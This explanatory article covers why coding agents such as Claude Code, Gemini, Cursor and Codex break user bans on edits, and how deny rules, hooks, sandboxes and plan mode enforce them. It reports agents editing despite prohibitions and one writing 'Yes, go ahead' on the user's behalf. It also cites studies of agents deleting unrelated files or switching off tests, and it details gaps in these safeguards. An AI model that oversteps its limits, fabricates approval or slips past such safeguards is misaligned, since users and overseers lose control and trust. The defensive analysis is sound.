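One developer in the discussion on frontpage reported asking an agent whether a button could change from red to blue, after which the agent changed it. The developer did want the change eventually, but had only asked a question. Another commenter found the agent's interpretation reasonable, because people often phrase requests as questions. But if the user has just said "don't code yet", an ambiguous question is poor evidence that the ban is over.

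A prohibition may fail even when it specifies exactly what will lift it. In *Critical Bug Report*, netcyber reports telling Gemini in Google's AI Studio not to write or change code without an explicit command such as "Proceed" or "Apply changes". The model acknowledged the rule and then repeatedly broke it.

The model can also write the approval itself. A Gemini CLI user in the frontpage discussion wanted only an analysis of a bug, but reported that the agent asked whether to go ahead, wrote "Yes, go ahead" on the user's behalf, and started work. This is one person's report.

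A ban is more likely to survive compaction if it says how long it applies. When gpt-oss-120b summarized tool-using sessions using Anthropic's compaction prompt, it kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints. Adding "For the rest of this session" alone raised this to 18.5%, and calling the constraint important alone raised it to 22.0%. With both additions, it kept 24.1%, so about three quarters were still lost.

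### Do subagents inherit the ban?

An agent can obey a ban on edits and still delegate the work to a subagent that never received the ban. According to OpenCode's *Agents*, each agent has its own system prompt and permissions. A longer planning prompt in the OpenCode change mentioned above tells the main agent to give a planning subagent any background that may help with its task. That background might include a user's ban on edits, but the instruction doesn't specifically require the main agent to pass the ban on.

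Delegation therefore carries a risk similar to that of compaction, because one model chooses which of the user's instructions to pass to another. Rules that the harness attaches automatically, such as Claude Code's malware warning, can reach subagents even if the main agent doesn't pass them on.

Some developers have tried to stop subagents from making edits that their parent agent was told not to make. The planning reminder in version 0.1.0 of tidev forbids edits and other changes to the system. Version 0.2.0 adds that the agent must not "delegate to fixer subagents". During planning, Claude Code goes further and blocks subagents that can write, according to *plan mode*, an outside account of its design. No one has yet measured how often a subagent breaks a ban that only its parent received.

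### Repeating the rule

Repeating a ban makes it recent again and shows that it still applies. Gamage reports that restating the rules before compliance had collapsed restored it without retraining. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the share of sessions with forbidden deletions from 30% to 13%. The rule was in the context in the remaining sessions with deletions, so its absence can't explain them.

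Repeating a constraint throughout a conversation also made it more likely to appear in the summary, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. A user who replied to netcyber starts every request to Gemini with an instruction to answer without writing code or changing files. The user says this works "quite well but also not always", and that Gemini increasingly ignores the rule when the instruction isn't repeated.

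A user can repeat a ban only when sending a message, and the agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the next one. By the time it finds the bug, the latest reminder could be tens of thousands of tokens back. A harness can repeat the rule much more often. *plan mode* reports that Claude Code adds its planning reminder to every call to the model, which keeps the rule near the end of the context while the agent works.

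## What makes a prohibition hold?

A harness can repeat a prohibition many times, but each reminder works only if the model follows it. A program can also check the agent's changes afterwards and reject any that break a rule, or the harness and the operating system can deny the agent permission to make those changes. These safeguards have different gaps, so a user who cares about a ban can combine them.

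### Instructions and purpose-built tools

Instructions help most when they clear up a doubt that would otherwise lead the agent to edit. Agents have made fewer unwanted changes when told that they may leave the code alone, when told in one sentence which source takes precedence, and when told exactly what the user has authorised, though these instructions did not help with every model or task.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Misbehavior*, argue that better prompts can't solve the problem, because agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge. They built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real repositories, such as writing one function, deleting a named file or moving a function to another file. They then checked each run for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of their results on file-management tasks, before any remedy:

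| Agent and model | Changed unrelated files | Deleted files it had no reason to delete | Average over all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 1.0% | 24.0% | 11.9% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 2.0% | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 21.5% | 8.5% | 15.1% |

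In 59.3% of runs on tasks that asked for a single function, GPT-5 in OpenHands also changed the function description it had been given. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%.

To reduce these misbehaviours, Do and colleagues offer CODE-KIT, which gives the agent guidelines about them and tools built to avoid them. It reduced misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and the agents completed more of their tasks.

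The overall score also covers invalid syntax, reading the wrong files and failing the task, so we can't tell from these reductions how many unwanted edits CODE-KIT prevented. We also can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines, which are a kind of prompt. The models are more than a year old.

### Checking the agent's changes

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in a project instruction file into small programs that check the agent's work. A language model first rewrites each rule so it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes the check.

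The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, for instance, forbids the command "npm run compile". ContextCov blocks that command before it runs and returns a message with the broken rule and what to do instead. For rules about the code itself, ContextCov examines the files after the agent edits them and reports each violation with its line number, so that the agent can correct it before finishing. When a rule needs judgment, such as whether one component is misusing another's stored settings, ContextCov uses a language model to check for violations and only issues a warning.

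Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks and allowed every method five rounds of feedback. Agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints under ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when they had only the written instructions and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work. ContextCov didn't reduce the share of bugs the agents fixed, and its feedback cost less than a third as much as the model's reviews.

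About one in nine constraints still failed. A generated check can also be wrong if the model misreads the rule, and Sharma leaves out rules too vague to check.

A ban on all edits needs no such translation, because the project should be unchanged afterward. A user can run "git status" before and after the session and compare the lists. By default, the command doesn't list ignored files, and it never covers files outside the repository. This check also can't prevent edits, because it only finds them afterward. Undoing an edit to a committed file takes seconds, but in the case of the Windows junctions, the agent's script destroyed the local Git history along with the files.

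### Does Claude Code's plan mode block edits?

Published accounts of Claude Code's plan mode disagree. For *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) inspected the program in December 2025 and found that the file-writing tools were still present. Ronacher found no enforcement other than recurring prompts saying that the agent was in read-only mode.

eyesofish, in *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, came to the same conclusion from the source code and then tried it out. While in plan mode, the developer told the agent to forget the ban on edits and add "Hello World!" to a file, and the agent did so at once. But *plan mode*, also based on source code, describes a permission system that intercepts writes before the tool runs. Both readings of the code place the planning reminder at the same line of the same file, so they probably describe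 the same version or two close ones.

Anthropic's current documentation, which mentions versions up to 2.1.311, explains most of the conflict. Anthropic states that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions with access to "bypass permissions", a mode that skips almost every approval prompt. In these sessions, Claude Code still tells the model not to edit, but if the model tries anyway, the edit goes through.

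| Session in plan mode | File edits | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal, bypass permissions available | Run without asking | Run without asking, with a few exceptions |
| Any other session, with automatic review on (the default where available) | Blocked until the user approves the plan | A second model reviews most of them |
| Any other session, with automatic review off or unavailable | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Claude Code asks about any command outside a built-in read-only list |

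The exception applies even when bypass mode is available but not active. One startup flag removes plan mode's block just by adding bypass mode to the modes that the user can reach with a keyboard shortcut.

This exception probably explains both prompt-only reports. Ronacher habitually gives Claude Code every permission, and eyesofish could cycle through a list of modes that included bypass, which appears only in sessions started with it enabled. But neither author gives a version number, and Anthropic doesn't say when the exception began, so nobody can confirm from these pages how plan mode worked in December 2025. Ronacher recalls that plan mode used to ask for approval "all the time", which suggests that it had a permission check at some earlier point.

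The presence of the editing tools is weak evidence either way. Ronacher noticed that the agent uses the edit tool to write its plan, a Markdown file, so Claude Code can't simply remove the tool during planning.

Plan mode's block on edits is fairly strong where it applies. In applications built on Claude Code's development kit, an edit attempted during planning goes to the application for approval even if another rule would have allowed it. Subagents also inherit plan mode, even if their own settings permit edits, so the block still applies when a parent agent delegates work without passing on the user's ban.

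Plan mode's main weakness is the shell, because a command that looks like part of the investigation can change files. Plan mode is also designed to end in an approved plan, and approval switches the session to a mode in which Claude starts editing. A user can approve the plan by accident, because the shortcut for leaving plan mode also approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

Plan mode may push the model to do more than answer when the user only wants an answer. The instructions reproduced in *plan mode* tell the model to end each turn by either asking a question or submitting a plan. But the tool for submitting plans comes with a warning, which Ronacher quotes, not to use it for research tasks.

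### Automatic review and approval prompts

Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been Claude Code's built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, so most people who start it without choosing a mode get auto mode. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

The classifier applies limits that the user states in chat. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks attempts to push code to a shared repository, and only a later message from the user can lift the ban. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code approves ordinary edits inside the project before it consults the classifier. So in auto mode, only the model's own compliance stops it from editing a project file after the user types "Don't change anything". Even when the classifier does review an action, compaction may already have removed the message that stated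 the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Manual mode asks the user before most edits and commands. This catches an unwanted edit if the user reads the prompt, but a user who has already seen fifty prompts may not read the next one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The lower rate may be because most individual requests are fine. Still, a user who approves nearly everything can easily approve a forbidden edit out of habit.

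By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node command, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing anything. 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so plan mode's exception isn't rare.

### Codex, OpenCode and Cursor

When Codex is used only to investigate code, the file-access setting matters more than the approval setting. If file access is read-only, a write fails whatever the model generates, whereas an approval setting leaves the decision to a user who may be in a hurry. A strict approval setting is still needed, because approving a command to run outside the sandbox removes the read-only limit for that command.

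In OpenCode, users can set editing to allow, ask or deny for each agent. A planning agent with editing set to deny can't use the edit tool. But if it can run any shell command, it can still change files that way. Users who switch to the building agent to look something up also lose the restriction.

Cursor users have reported on its forum that the agent edits files in plan mode. In *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode instead of only proposing a plan*, a user shows four edited files, and a reply calls this a bug. The user had seen it only with Composer 1 and thought other models had understood from the prompt that they should only propose changes. If so, plan mode relied on the model to follow the prompt, at least for those edits. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a reply confirms that it was a bug for Cursor to start work without waiting for approval. The model in that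 case also claimed that the user had written an instruction to implement the plan.

A third report, *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, is harder to judge. The agent edited files while system reminders still told it not to, and the displayed mode had switched from "plan" to "agent" by itself. However, the user had just written "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script", which many people would read as a request for an edit. These posts show that Cursor's plan mode has failed, but they don't establish how often it fails or which current versions are affected.

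### Deny rules, hooks and sandboxes

A deny rule in Claude Code blocks a tool, or some uses of it, in every mode, including bypass. Claude Code checks deny rules before ask or allow rules, and a narrower allow rule can't make an exception. To forbid edits everywhere except in a notes folder, a user has to write the exception into the deny list.

Users can easily write a deny rule that does nothing. Claude Code accepts a rule against using the Write tool in a particular folder but never applies it, because it checks file paths only against Edit and Read rules. To protect a folder such as docs, the user has to deny "Edit(docs/**)", which covers every built-in tool that edits files. A rule that names the Write tool without a folder does work.

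Deny rules also follow links, so they still apply when a path runs through a Windows junction into a protected folder. But they don't cover files that a program opens for itself, so they wouldn't have prevented the deletions in the stock-options project, which were made by a script. Rules about shell commands are limited too, because they match the text of a command in its usual form, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a security boundary.

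Mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks, are another exception. On a personal account without centrally managed settings, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point. Claude Code runs one kind, called PreToolUse, before each tool call. The script receives the proposed call and can block it. In an example from Anthropic, the script compares the path of each edit with a list of protected files, blocks any edit that matches and sends the model a message explaining why.

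Hooks can apply tests that a rule can't express, such as "no edits until the user has opened a ticket", and can send the model a message about what to do instead. But a hook is a program that the user has to write and maintain, and it catches only what its author thought to test for. It also can't control what a command does after letting it start. A broken hook can let actions through. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option to its development kit that blocks an action when the hook fails. Without that option, the action goes ahead.

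A sandbox works at the level of the operating system, so it also limits the programs that a command starts. It is the only one of these measures that reliably stops a test suite or a profiler from writing where it shouldn't. But a sandbox can still allow some writes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts where shell commands can write, but they can still delete the project folder they run in. By default, Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode it does this without asking. A strict setting turns off these retries.

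A read-only sandbox makes the agent less useful, because many test suites write caches or reports and fail if they can't. The agent may then report an error caused by the sandbox, not the code.

### What should a blocked agent do instead?

Some agents have worked around file locks to finish their tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ImpasseBench to study what agents do when they are blocked. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the environment in 12 ways, for example by making the source code read-only or the tests unreadable. Some faults went away if the agent retried, while others needed outside help.

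Each agent had 80 steps. For every run with a lasting fault, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. On average, this took about seven or eight steps. They then looked at what the agent did next, in 19,371 runs with eight model configurations.

When only outside help could fix the problem, agents gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs. About a third of the time, they still continued until they ran out of steps. Some also tried things they had no authority to do, such as switching off the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

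Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a tool to end the run and ask a human for help, with instructions on when to use it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exhausted their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unauthorised attempt after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents could already stop without the tool by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, so the tool did more than provide a way out. Chen and colleagues think it shows the model that not completing the task is acceptable.

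That explanation fits an agent whose training rewarded only working patches. Asking for help gives the agent another way to finish. When a user forbids edits, the agent can likewise finish by explaining the fault and including the proposed change as text in its answer. This lets it share everything it has worked out without touching the files.

The evidence is indirect, though. The agents in ImpasseBench were blocked by a technical fault rather than a user's wishes. They also received the tool and new instructions at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement.

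The benefit also varied by model, from large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost none for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which hardly ever used the tool. For that model, the researchers wrote a monitor that detects signs that a run is blocked and prompts the agent to review what remains to be done. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the share that succeeded once the environment worked again from 7.6% to 21.8%.

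Offering help led a few agents to give up on faults that a retry would have cleared. Agents nearly always named the problem when they asked for help, but in 35.7% of requests they only partly described their progress and what they had tested.

### A setup for "investigate, change nothing"

Suppose a user wants Claude Code to find out why a function is slow without changing the project. The agent has to run the program to measure it, so the user can't take away the shell. Plan mode alone would stop most direct edits, but it wouldn't reliably stop a profiler from leaving files behind. The following arrangement covers both direct edits and leftover files.

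First, the user saves the output of "git status", including ignored files, and adds these settings to the project:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "deny": ["Edit", "Write", "NotebookEdit"]
  }
}
```

The value "default" is the internal name for Manual mode, and the three deny rules remove the editing tools. Plan mode would work poorly with these rules because the agent needs an editing tool to write its plan.

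Next, the user starts a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the disk. The project folder appears in it as read-only, next to an empty scratch folder where programs can write. Claude Code runs inside the container, so the restriction applies to its own tools as well as to the shell. The user then types:

"Find out why this function is slow. Leave every project file as it is. You can write temporary files in the scratch folder. If you need to change the project to find the answer, stop and tell me what you would change. Put any suggested fix in your reply."

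| Layer | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Makes the agent less likely to try an edit, and gives it somewhere to put the fix | The model may disregard it, or compaction may drop it |
| Deny rules | Remove the tools for direct edits, even if the model forgets the request | Edits through the shell |
| Manual mode | Lets the user inspect commands that aren't on the read-only list | Commands that the user approves without reading, or has already allowed |
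| Read-only project folder | Stops writes by any program, including accidental ones | Anything outside the folder that the container can reach, such as a live database |
| "git status" afterwards | Shows whether the other layers worked | Files outside the repository, and damage already done |

If the agent decides to rewrite the function, it has no Edit tool to call. It might try a shell command instead, which the user can refuse. If the user approves the command by mistake, the write fails because the folder is read-only. The last two sentences of the request then give the agent a reason to stop and report instead of looking for another way to make the edit.

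The same protection also prevents accidental edits. A profiler writes its results to the scratch folder if the agent sets the output path correctly, and otherwise stops with an error. A test suite that regenerates its reference files will also fail, so the user may have to copy the project into the scratch folder and let the agent run the tests there, which is slower but harmless.

The container should hold no passwords or keys for live systems, since a read-only folder does nothing to protect a database elsewhere.

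For an unattended run, the user can replace Manual mode with Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, which refuses every call that would otherwise need approval. The user then has to add an allow rule for the profiler before the run. For a simple investigation in Codex, the user can replace the container with the read-only file setting and keep the same request and the same check afterwards.

Most questions don't need all of these measures. If the project is committed to Git and the agent can't reach anything valuable outside it, the three deny rules and a clear request will usually be enough, and any stray file is easy to remove. The read-only folder is worth setting up when there is uncommitted work, another program watches the folder for changes, or the agent will run unattended.

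To apply the suggested fix, the user has to remove the deny rules and start a session with a writable project folder. Typing "go ahead" won't lift the restrictions, because they don't depend on the conversation.
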